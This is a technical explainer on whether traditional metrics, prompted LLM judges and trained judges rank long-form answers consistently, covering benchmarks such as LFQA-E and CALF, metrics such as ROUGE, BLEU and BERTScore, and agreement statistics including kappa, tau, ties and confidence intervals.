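# Do traditional metrics, prompted judges and trained judges rank long answers the same way?

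## Long answers and the three kinds of automatic evaluator

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open-ended question with a paragraph or more of explanation, rather than a name, a date or a short phrase. Language models now write so many long answers that people comparing the models can read only a sample, so they leave most of the marking to automatic evaluators. The three kinds of evaluator are traditional metrics, which mostly measure how closely an answer resembles a trusted text; general language models prompted to judge; and models trained to judge. Any of them can rank answers by quality, and those rankings can be used to rank the models that wrote the answers. Developers often report the ranking from a single evaluator, which is harmless only if the others would have produced a similar one.

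### What counts as a long answer

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), the first large dataset for long-form question answering, gathered 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and described the task as giving elaborate, in-depth answers to open-ended questions. Some later researchers put more emphasis on retrieving documents, and others on length. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reviewed these definitions and proposed a stricter one, in which a long-form question expresses a single, well-defined need for information that takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description to meet. This excludes requests for personal advice, code or poems, and anything that a yes, a no or a single fact would settle. The definition does not use length as the test, because one question can have correct answers of very different lengths. The paper's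 five annotators reached only moderate agreement when they applied the definition to harder cases.

Answers described as "long" vary widely in length. The answers in one widely discussed set of examination questions average between 128 and 162 words. The research reports, surveys and stories that Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected for *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* average more than 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is dozens of times longer. Most earlier tests of judges used texts of a few hundred tokens at most, so most of what researchers know about evaluators comes from shorter texts.

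### One question and its reference answer

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test set, of 1,625 questions and 7,649 pairs of answers from examinations and online queries. One question, from a Chinese postgraduate entrance examination, is "What are the classifications and percentages of white blood cells?" The benchmark grew out of a smaller one in *CALF* (Fan, Zhong and colleagues, 2024).

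Each question in these sets has a reference answer, a trusted answer that evaluators can compare other answers to. Here the reference answer divides white blood cells into granular cells (neutrophils 50–70%, eosinophils 0.5–5%, basophils 0–1%) and non-granular cells (lymphocytes 20–40%, monocytes 3–8%).

Exact matching, the usual way to mark short answers, gives full credit if the answer and the reference are the same string and none otherwise. That works for "Paris" but not for the white blood cells, where a good answer could start with the lymphocytes, write "agranulocytes" for "non-granular cells", or add a sentence on what each cell does. An answer that left out the basophils would get the same zero as an answer about red blood cells. Even this is an easy case, since most of the reference consists of names and numbers. Another examination question is why the Yangtze estuary has so many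 sandbars. The reference explains this by a heavy load of sediment, flat ground that slows the water, and tides that push the current back, and these causes can be worded in many ways. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), exact match and related metrics that give partial credit for shared words suit the long and varied answers of modern models less and less.

A marker looks for the information in an answer, however it is worded. A key point is one piece of information that a good answer needs. Coverage is the share of the reference's key points that an answer contains, and information density is the number of relevant, correct key points per unit of length. These two measures can rank answers differently. If each cell type with its percentage counts as one key point, the reference has five. An answer that gives four of them in 40 words has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of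 10 key points per 100 words. One that gives all five in 250 words has full coverage but a density of only 2 per 100 words. An evaluator that prefers the second answer may be rewarding the extra key point or just the length, and its verdict alone does not show which.

The extra words can be useful. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) counts sentences by function in long answers from Reddit users, paid annotators and Wikipedia. Around half of the sentences did something other than answer the question directly, such as give an example or background, which some readers need.

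### The three families

A traditional metric gives an answer a numerical score, nearly always by comparing it with a reference answer. ROUGE and BLEU count the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a small language model to turn each word into a vector, then measures how closely the two texts' vectors match, so synonyms can earn credit. A few metrics need no reference. GPT-2 perplexity, for instance, measures how predictable the text is to an old language model, so it gauges fluency more than content. All of these metrics cost almost nothing to run. The main expense is the reference, which someone who knows the subject has to write. Exams are an attractive source because teachers have already written the reference answers.

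A prompted judge is a general language model that follows written instructions, with no training for the job. Chen and colleagues write it as a function, $J(I, C) = (e, z)$. The instruction $I$ contains the original question, the form of judgment wanted and any extras, such as a reference or a list of criteria (a rubric). The content $C$ is the answer or answers to be judged. The model returns an optional explanation $e$ and the judgment $z$. In the LFQA-E prompt, a fair example, the model is given the question, the reference and two responses. It is instructed to treat the reference as the only basis for judgment and to write a brief analysis, followed by a verdict that the first response is better, the second is better, or they are equal.

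Prompted judges can be used with or without a reference, which is a large part of their appeal. But *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes them as much slower and more expensive than traditional metrics. When Fan and colleagues timed judges on LFQA-E, OpenAI's GPT-4o took 3.56 seconds per question and cost $35.60 for the English part of the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took about 14 seconds per question.

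A trained judge also starts as a language model, but its developers then adjust its weights on a collection of judgments. Some trained judges, such as Auto-J and Prometheus, write a critique and then a verdict, so their output looks much like a prompted judge's. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, and usually give each answer a single score with no explanation. They typically read the question and the answer and need no reference. Most of the work comes early, in collecting the judgments and training the model. After that, a reward model can be very fast. Skywork-Reward-Llama took 0.21 seconds per question in the same timings. But Qwen2.5-32B, a general model with an ordinary prompt, took only 0.27, so a judge's speed seems to depend at least as much on its size and where it runs as on whether it is trained or prompted.

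The three families are not clearly separated. In CALF, Fan and colleagues classed seven evaluators as traditional metrics, including BLEURT, BARTScore and UniEval, which are trained neural models. BLEURT was even trained on human ratings, so on a strict reading it is a trained judge. Jahan and colleagues call BLEURT and BARTScore learned scoring models and class UniEval as a language-model judge. CALF later became LFQA-E, which has five categories. Reward models and judges that write critiques are in separate categories, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are separate from other prompted judges.

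BLEURT can reasonably be classed as a traditional metric, since it is small, takes little compute and measures similarity to a reference, like ROUGE. But an average over "traditional metrics" then mixes word counts with neural networks, and an average over "trained judges" can mix models that generate explanations with models that output only a score. Results for a named evaluator are therefore safer to rely on than results for a family.

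### Scoring, comparing and ranking

An evaluator can score one answer, pick the better of two, or rank several. Scores convert easily into comparisons, because the answer with the higher score wins. Two ROUGE scores are almost never exactly equal, so Fan and colleagues rounded the scores of traditional metrics to two decimal places for CALF to allow ties.

People, at least, usually find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. To give an answer 7 out of 10, a marker must first decide what a 7 looks like, and an open-ended question has no single correct answer to anchor the scale. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) add in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that comparing spares annotators from applying precise definitions of each criterion and can reveal fine differences that a fixed scale would miss. However, a comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either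 answer is good.

Verdicts on single answers can then be used to rank the systems that wrote them. Han and Kim (2026) follow the usual method in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Judges decided each battle twice, with the answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system $i$ a strength $s_i$ such that its chance of beating system $j$ is $s_i / (s_i + s_j)$, and ranked nine systems by strength.

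Ranking two answers to the same question (answer-level ranking) and ranking models by the overall quality of their answers (system-level ranking) can give quite different results. Hwang and colleagues compared the scores of a benchmark for scientific reports with experts' preferences. The correlation was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 for systems, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Averaging lets random errors cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that always favours the same system.

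### Human verdicts as the yardstick

Researchers test an evaluator by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are human judgments of the same pairs (first better, second better or tie). For LFQA-E, annotators follow a fixed procedure. They list the key information in the reference, mark each item as accurate, inaccurate or missing in each answer, consider whatever the answer adds, and choose the answer that covers more and does so accurately. They give fluency little weight. In CALF, two annotators judged every pair independently, and a third decided when they disagreed.

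Other studies ask experts which answer they prefer, and experts differ. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In the fields with more than one specialist, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to differing priorities rather than carelessness. Some experts cared more about completeness than others did, and the questions didn't specify which qualities mattered most.

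Hwang and colleagues found that two experts gave the same label only 55% of the time, but agreement rose to about 83% when the researchers gave half credit to cases where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), too, annotators mostly differed over whether to call a tie and less often chose opposite winners.

Human judgment remains the standard because the answers are for people and nothing better is available. Non-experts are a weak substitute for experts. In interviews for *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), annotators said that they often didn't know the topic well enough to tell whether an answer was correct, and that paragraph-long answers were tiring to compare. Expert disagreement also limits how well an automatic evaluator can be expected to do. An evaluator that matches 52% of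 labels does almost as well as the experts, who matched each other on 55%.

The two kinds of gold label also measure different things. The LFQA-E procedure comes close to measuring coverage, while a free preference reflects style, clarity and whatever else the expert values. The same evaluator could therefore do well on one kind of label and badly on the other.

### What hangs on the choice of evaluator

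If two evaluators rank models differently, the choice between them determines which model a developer reports as better. Even evaluators of the same kind can disagree. Han and Kim ran five prompted judges over the same battles and compared each judge's ranking with the one from human votes. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each reached a correlation of 0.89, putting 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17, with 15 pairs in the wrong order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a Gemini judge and a Claude Sonnet judge disagreed on the order of 18–29% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, although some truncated answers affected the figures.

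Traditional metrics have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five small models on questions from Reddit. Falcon3-10B came first on the version of BLEU that counts single words, and Qwen2.5-7B came first on the version that also counts sequences of up to four words. The margins were tiny and the answers were shorter than 50 words, so the metrics failed to separate the models more than they contradicted each other.

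However, three judges from different companies ranked 11 models almost identically for *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. All three used the same detailed rubrics, which probably left less to each judge's preferences than Han and Kim's prompt, which simply asked which response was better. The choice of models may also have helped, because Hwang and colleagues found that agreement rises when the systems being compared differ clearly in quality.

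All of these swaps are within one family. Switching families changes the evaluator's inputs. ROUGE doesn't use the question, and a reward model usually doesn't use the reference, so there is less reason to expect the same ranking from them than from two language models given the same prompt.

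## How to measure whether two evaluators agree

If two evaluators pick the same winner in 60% of answer pairs, that may be strong or weak agreement, depending on how often they would match by chance, how the researchers handled ties, and how much the answers differed in quality. The common statistics treat these factors differently, so the choice of statistic can change which evaluator ranks best.

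### Verdicts on pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs on which an evaluator gives the gold label. For $N$ pairs with verdicts $v_i$ and gold labels $g_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v_i = g_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Putting a second evaluator's verdicts in place of the gold labels gives raw agreement. This needs no human labels, so it is much cheaper to obtain.

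Both figures include lucky matches. Cohen's kappa subtracts them:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, we multiply the share of pairs to which one evaluator gives that label by the share to which the other gives it, and $p_e$ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete.

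Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when verdicts are lopsided. Suppose every pair contains one answer from a student and one from a model, and two evaluators each prefer the model's answer in 80% of pairs. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is only 0.22. With evenly split verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

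### Rankings

With more than two answers or systems to order, researchers usually report a rank correlation. Kendall's tau looks at every possible pair of items. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then for $n$ items without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's rho uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each item:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

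Suppose one evaluator orders four answers ABCD and another orders them ABDC. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order and one, C and D, is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Two answers each move one place, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.80. Neither number is more correct; they differ because tau only counts reversed pairs, while rho gives more weight to long moves. Compared with ABCD, the orders ADCB and DABC each reverse three pairs, so tau is 0 for both, but rho is 0.2 for ADCB and −0.2 for DABC.

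Without ties, tau is just pairwise accuracy on another scale: $\tau = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$. A tau of 0.67 therefore means that five pairs in six are in the same order. Ties complicate this, and the usual correction is tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}},$$

where $T_x$ and $T_y$ are the numbers of pairs tied in only one of the two rankings. Spearman's rho copes with ties by giving tied items the average of their ranks and computing an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks.

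Two evaluators can correlate highly without agreeing. If a judge scores every answer one point lower than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs but never match. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 language-model judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa within or above the human range.

In Chen and colleagues' results on long documents, the best set-up depends on the statistic. Qwen3-Max with a reference was the most accurate, but Qwen3-32B with a rubric and its thinking mode off had the highest average rank correlations. The averages cover different data, but the order also reverses on the four sets of judgments that have both statistics, where Qwen3-Max has a higher accuracy (0.68 to 0.58) and a slightly lower Spearman's rho (0.55 to 0.56). For judgments of the structure of scientific surveys, one of the four sets,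 Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 0.60 and a tau-b of 0.67. Without ties, that tau-b would mean an accuracy of 0.83. The gap must come from ties or from failed judgments, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong when they computed accuracy.

### Agreement with people and agreement between evaluators

Agreement among judges can be poor evidence that the judges are right, though studies often use it that way. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five language models and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. On task quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% as high, and the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

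Simple arithmetic connects the two kinds of agreement. Take two-way choices with no ties, and let two evaluators be right on shares $a$ and $b$ of the pairs. If they err independently, both are right on a share $ab$ and both are wrong on a share $(1-a)(1-b)$. With only two options, evaluators that are both wrong have picked the same answer. So

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used this formula to compare people with image classifiers. For two evaluators that are each right 60% of the time, it gives an expected agreement of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, or 52%. If each evaluator picks the first and second answers equally often, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Two evaluators can therefore both be more accurate than a coin toss and still agree barely more often than chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes that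 independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree 90.5% of the time.

(Geirhos and colleagues also compute a kappa, but from whether each observer is right or wrong rather than from the verdicts. Theirs is exactly 0 for independent errors, where the kappa on verdicts is 0.04.)

If the errors are not independent, agreement can be almost anything. Suppose each evaluator is wrong on 40 of 100 pairs. If the two sets of errors never overlap, the evaluators disagree on 80 pairs and agree on 20. If they are wrong on the same 40 pairs, they agree on all 100. In general, with a correlation of $r$ between their errors,

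$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b) + 2r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Low agreement between two evaluators limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they agree on a share $g$ of pairs, their average accuracy is at most $(1+g)/2$. With 52% agreement, for example, it is at most 76%. Even complete agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both evaluators could be wrong.

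Accuracy constrains agreement less when evaluators can label a pair a tie, because two evaluators can both be wrong and still disagree. If two independent evaluators are each right 60% of the time and otherwise pick at random between the two wrong labels, they both choose the right label on 36% of pairs and the same wrong label on 8%, so they agree on 44%.

A kappa computed on errors also can't be high when one evaluator is much more accurate than the other (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, 2025), so a low value may just reflect that difference in accuracy. For example, evaluators that are right on 90% and 60% of pairs can agree on at most 70% of them, which limits their kappa to about 0.29.

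### How often evaluators share errors

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

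Shared errors also raise agreement between model judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for judges. Each was right on 91–93% of pairs, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. On pairs about safety, their accuracy averaged 71% and the error correlation was 0.60. If the judges are equally accurate on the safety pairs, the formula above gives about 84% agreement, compared with 59% if their errors were independent. Someone who saw only the 84% agreement would probably overestimate the judges' accuracy.

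The effective number of independent judges in a panel of $n$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten members (five small open models, each with two prompts) and an average correlation of 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine stronger models decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, and found them worth 2.2. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% that independent voting would produce. Items that are hard for everyone could explain some shared errors, but Kohli attributed only 7% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty.

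All these evaluators are language models, and none of the tasks involved answers thousands of words long. Evaluators that differ more may share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. ROUGE and a prompted judge differ even more in how they work. Two mediocre evaluators from different families could therefore agree barely more often than chance, even if neither is useless. They could also agree for a bad reason, such as a shared preference for longer answers.

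### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

Low agreement on single answers can coexist with near-perfect agreement about which system is better. Suppose system A really is better than system B, and an evaluator favours A's answer on 60% of questions. With 25 independent questions, it puts A first if A wins at least 13:

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{25-k} \approx 0.85.$$

With 500 questions, the expected score is 300 wins to 200, and the chance that A fails to get a majority is less than one in 10,000.

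If a second evaluator is also right 60% of the time and its errors are independent of the first's, the two pick the same answer on 52% of single questions. Although neither evaluator becomes more accurate, they name the same system as better about 74% of the time after 25 questions and practically always after 500.

A shared bias, by contrast, can make two evaluators agree on the wrong system. If A is better but B's answers are longer, and both evaluators favour longer answers, each might prefer A on only 45% of questions. The chance that an evaluator ranks A first is then about 31% after 25 questions and 1% after 500, so with enough questions the two evaluators will almost always agree that B is better.

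This is why it matters whether researchers take averages before or after computing a correlation. Let $x_{ij}$ and $z_{ij}$ be two evaluators' scores for system $i$ on question $j$, with $M$ questions. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, define the two versions, here with answers in place of summaries, as

$$r_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\text{corr}_i\,(x_{ij}, z_{ij}), \qquad r_{\text{system}} = \text{corr}_i\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_{ij}\Big).$$

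Answer-level agreement is an average of several correlations, while system-level agreement is a single correlation between the evaluators' average scores for each system, and is usually higher. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and judges rated the behaviour of 25 models. They agreed best on guardedness, where the correlation was 0.60 for single samples and 0.78 for averages per model.

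Averaging also makes a ranking more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, since a metric with a constant bias can produce equally stable rankings. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), the same metric gave noticeably different rankings on two random samples of 100 documents, with a tau typically between 0.6 and 0.8. With all 11,490 test documents, the rankings hardly changed from sample to sample.

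### Ties

Most reward models and traditional metrics almost never give two answers the same score, but people often judge two answers equal. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that expert scores tied on 42–53% of pairs of translations, while two metrics that output decimals tied on 0.1–1.3%. GPT-4, prompted for a score, tied on 47–70% because it used only a few round numbers.

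An evaluator that never ties is wrong on every pair that people call a tie, so if half the gold labels are ties, its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Leaving out the tied pairs avoids this problem but makes the task easier. In *MindTailor* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on 66% of pairs with ties included, and on 82% of the pairs that neither had called a tie. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie, and a language model's scores matched their preference on 41 of the other 57. That is 72% agreement, but if the model never tied, its agreement across all 96 comparisons would be 43%.

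Two metrics can have almost the same rank correlation with human scores even when one reproduces ties much better. In an example from *Ties Matter*, people score six items 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The first reproduces the ties and gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.93. The second gets 9 right, an accuracy of 0.60, because it separates six pairs that people scored equally. But their rank correlations, measured by tau-b, are 0.78 and 0.77.

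Tau-b is also undefined when an evaluator gives every answer to a question the same score. Researchers commonly drop such questions from the average, so an evaluator can end up with a higher average tau-b if it gives every answer the same score on hard questions.

Researchers therefore often create ties, most simply by rounding scores, as in CALF (LFQA-E keeps three decimals). Rounding is somewhat arbitrary. If scores are rounded to two decimals, 0.546 and 0.554 tie but 0.554 and 0.556 don't, although they are closer together. The number of ties also depends on the metric's scale, so the same rounding can produce many ties for one metric and hardly any for another.

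Deutsch and colleagues propose "tie calibration" instead. For each metric, they try every possible threshold $\epsilon$, treat two scores that differ by less than $\epsilon$ as tied, and keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. This is fairer to metrics that never tie, but it allows A to tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Finding the best threshold also requires human labels, and the threshold may not carry over to new data. For Chinese–English translation, it did not carry over between two years' data, probably because the share of pairs that humans rated as tied had risen from 23% to 41%.

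The choice of agreement statistic can greatly change a metric's rank. On English–German translation, the GPT-4 metric ranked first of 18 by tau-b, fifteenth by an older version of tau that penalises ties, and sixth by accuracy after tie calibration. In the same comparison, a dummy metric that called every pair a tie had an accuracy of 53.4%, against 60.5% for the best real metric. When ties are common, an accuracy near 55% may therefore be little better than calling every pair a tie.

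### Close pairs

All of these figures fall when the answers are close in quality. An evaluator's score reflects the quality of an answer plus some error. The error rarely changes the verdict when one answer is far better, but it determines the verdict when the two are nearly equal, so accuracy drifts towards 50%. Agreement between evaluators falls too, unless their errors have a common source such as length, in which case they can keep agreeing while both become less accurate.

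Human labels also get noisier when the two answers in a pair are closer in quality, which lowers measured accuracy further. If the evaluator and the gold labels are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they match on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs, so the measured accuracy understates the evaluator's real accuracy by 12 points. If both are right only 60% of the time on closer pairs, they match on 52%.

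The evidence mostly suggests that evaluators agree more when the answers differ more in quality. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people and a judge compare arguments for persuasiveness. The judge's choices correlated with the share of people who preferred each argument at 0.49 overall and 0.66 on pairs with a large quality gap, where people were also more consistent. However, a measure of the judge's performance relative to individual annotators barely changed with the gap. The test is also weaker because the gaps were defined by the judge's own earlier verdicts.

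In their 2022 study of summarisation, Deutsch and colleagues found almost no correlation between ROUGE and human rankings for systems less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart. Recent papers on the same data reported an average improvement of 0.5 points, so researchers were using ROUGE to compare systems whose scores were too close for it to reliably predict human rankings.

Accuracy on one benchmark is hard to compare with accuracy on another. Fan and colleagues deliberately made LFQA-E difficult by pairing student answers with similar marks, forum answers with similar numbers of votes, and answers from two models of similar ability. An evaluator should be less accurate on these pairs than on pairs drawn at random, even if the answers are equally long.

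### Confidence intervals

All these statistics would change somewhat with a different sample of questions. For the 57 comparisons without ties in *Rational Clarification*, the 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from 59% to 82%. Even with 400 independent pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Researchers usually estimate 95% confidence intervals for kappa and rank correlations by bootstrapping. From a data set of $M$ questions, they draw $M$ at random with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute the statistic on this sample and repeat the process thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

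What to resample depends on the claim. Resampling questions but keeping the same systems gives an interval for those systems only. To say how an evaluator will do on new systems, researchers need to resample systems as well. Deutsch and colleagues tested this in the 2021 study by computing 95% intervals on half the data and checking how often they contained the system-level correlation on the other half. The intervals contained it only 58–70% of the time when the researchers resampled just the inputs, and 82–98% of the time when they resampled both inputs and systems.

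Properly computed intervals can be very wide. On one set of news summaries by 16 systems, the tau between ROUGE-2 (which counts shared two-word sequences) and human judgments was somewhere between −0.09 and 0.84. ROUGE-2 might have put anywhere from 9% to more than half of the system pairs in the wrong order.

Several verdicts on the same item also don't count as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 answer pairs with ten judges' votes on each and tested whether the preferred answers won significantly more votes. On one dataset, they got a significant result in 79% of draws when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each answer pair as one observation. Long-answer benchmarks that make several pairs from each question have a similar problem, because those pairs share a reference and often an answer, so it is safer to resample whole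 questions.

One evaluator can be better than another even when their confidence intervals overlap. Because both were tested on the same answers, a direct test of the difference can be much more sensitive than comparing intervals. A permutation test puts the two evaluators' scores on a common scale, randomly swaps them for individual answers, and recomputes the difference between the evaluators' correlations with human judgments. If random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Using this test, Deutsch and colleagues found that BERTScore matched human judgments better than ROUGE in some settings, although nearly all the metrics' intervals overlapped.

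## How traditional metrics order long answers

Most traditional metrics come from translation and summarisation, where texts are short or have a set length. Open-ended questions have no such limit, so one good answer can be several times as long as another. Length affects each metric's score differently, and a metric's formula often shows which answer it will rank higher.

### Shared words

ROUGE-1 counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. A word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so writing "cells" ten times gains nothing if the reference has it once. For an answer of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words with $m$ words in common,

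$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Recall is the share of the reference's words that the answer contains, precision is the share of the answer's words that come from the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose the reference has 20 words, and compare a terse answer with a padded one:

| Answer | Words | Shared words | Recall | Precision | F1 |
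|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 24 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Padded | 60 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

ROUGE-1 can mean recall, which ranks the padded answer first, or F1, which ranks the terse one first. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) both define it as recall, though the *Guide* also mentions an F-measure variant. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues, 2021) describes it as F1. If a paper reports ROUGE-1 without naming the variant, readers can't tell which of the two answers would have ranked first.

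Recall suited Lin's tests of ROUGE, which used summaries from the Document Understanding Conference. Systems there wrote to lengths of about 10, 50, 100, 200 or 400 words, and human judges scored how much of a human-written summary each system's summary covered. When all the summaries are about equally long, a system can't raise its recall by padding.

F1 makes padding costly but doesn't rule it out. Adding $k$ words, $j$ of which match the reference, raises F1 whenever

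$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The padded answer has 36 more words than the terse one but only 2 more matches, or 6%, far below the 36% needed to raise F1. But scores on open-ended questions are usually much lower than 0.73. At an F1 of 0.2, extra text raises the score if just over 10% of its words match, and common words like "the", "of" and "is" can provide enough matches as long as the reference still has unmatched copies of them.

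ROUGE-L accounts for word order by finding the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length replaces $m$ in the formulas above. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share three of its four words, so ROUGE-1 gives both 0.75. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.50.

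This sensitivity to order can be a drawback in long answers. If an answer about white blood cells covers the non-granular ones first and the reference covers them last, the common subsequence can't include both groups in full, even if the answer contains every fact in the reference. Lin also defined a version for longer texts that compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the answer and combines the matches, so reordering sentences affects it less.

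BLEU is based on precision, and it counts sequences of up to four words as well as single words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the answer's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with the same cap on repeats. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the cap with a "translation" that consists of the word "the" seven times. The reference contains "the" twice, so $p_1$ is 2/7 instead of 1.

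Precision alone would favour very short answers, so the brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of any answer shorter than the reference. An answer half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score. Longer answers get no separate penalty because their extra words already lower precision. Both answers in the example are longer than the reference, so BP is 1 and the single-word part of BLEU, like F1, scores the terse answer higher (0.67 against 0.30).

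Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets, and they expected scores for single sentences to diverge from human judgment. If every reference has "economy of East Asia", a translation with "East Asian economy" loses points even though it means the same thing. BLEU relies on many sentences and several translators to even out these differences in wording. A comparison of two long answers against one reference has neither safeguard. BLEU also multiplies together the precisions for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so an answer that shares no four-word sequence with the reference scores zero unless the software applies smoothing.

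### Vectors and probabilities

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms because it compares vectors instead of the words themselves. For each token, only the closest match in the other text counts. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the vectors of reference token $i$ and answer token $j$, which is 1 if they point the same way. For a reference of $r$ tokens and an answer of $c$ tokens,

$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

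*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the paraphrase shares only one word with the reference.

Length affects BERTScore too. Recall matches each reference token to the most similar token anywhere in the answer, so extra text gives more chances of a close match. For precision, several answer tokens can match the same reference token, so repeating an on-topic word lowers the score little. Zhang and colleagues found that scores fall within a narrow range and suggest rescaling them against the average for random sentence pairs, which makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking.

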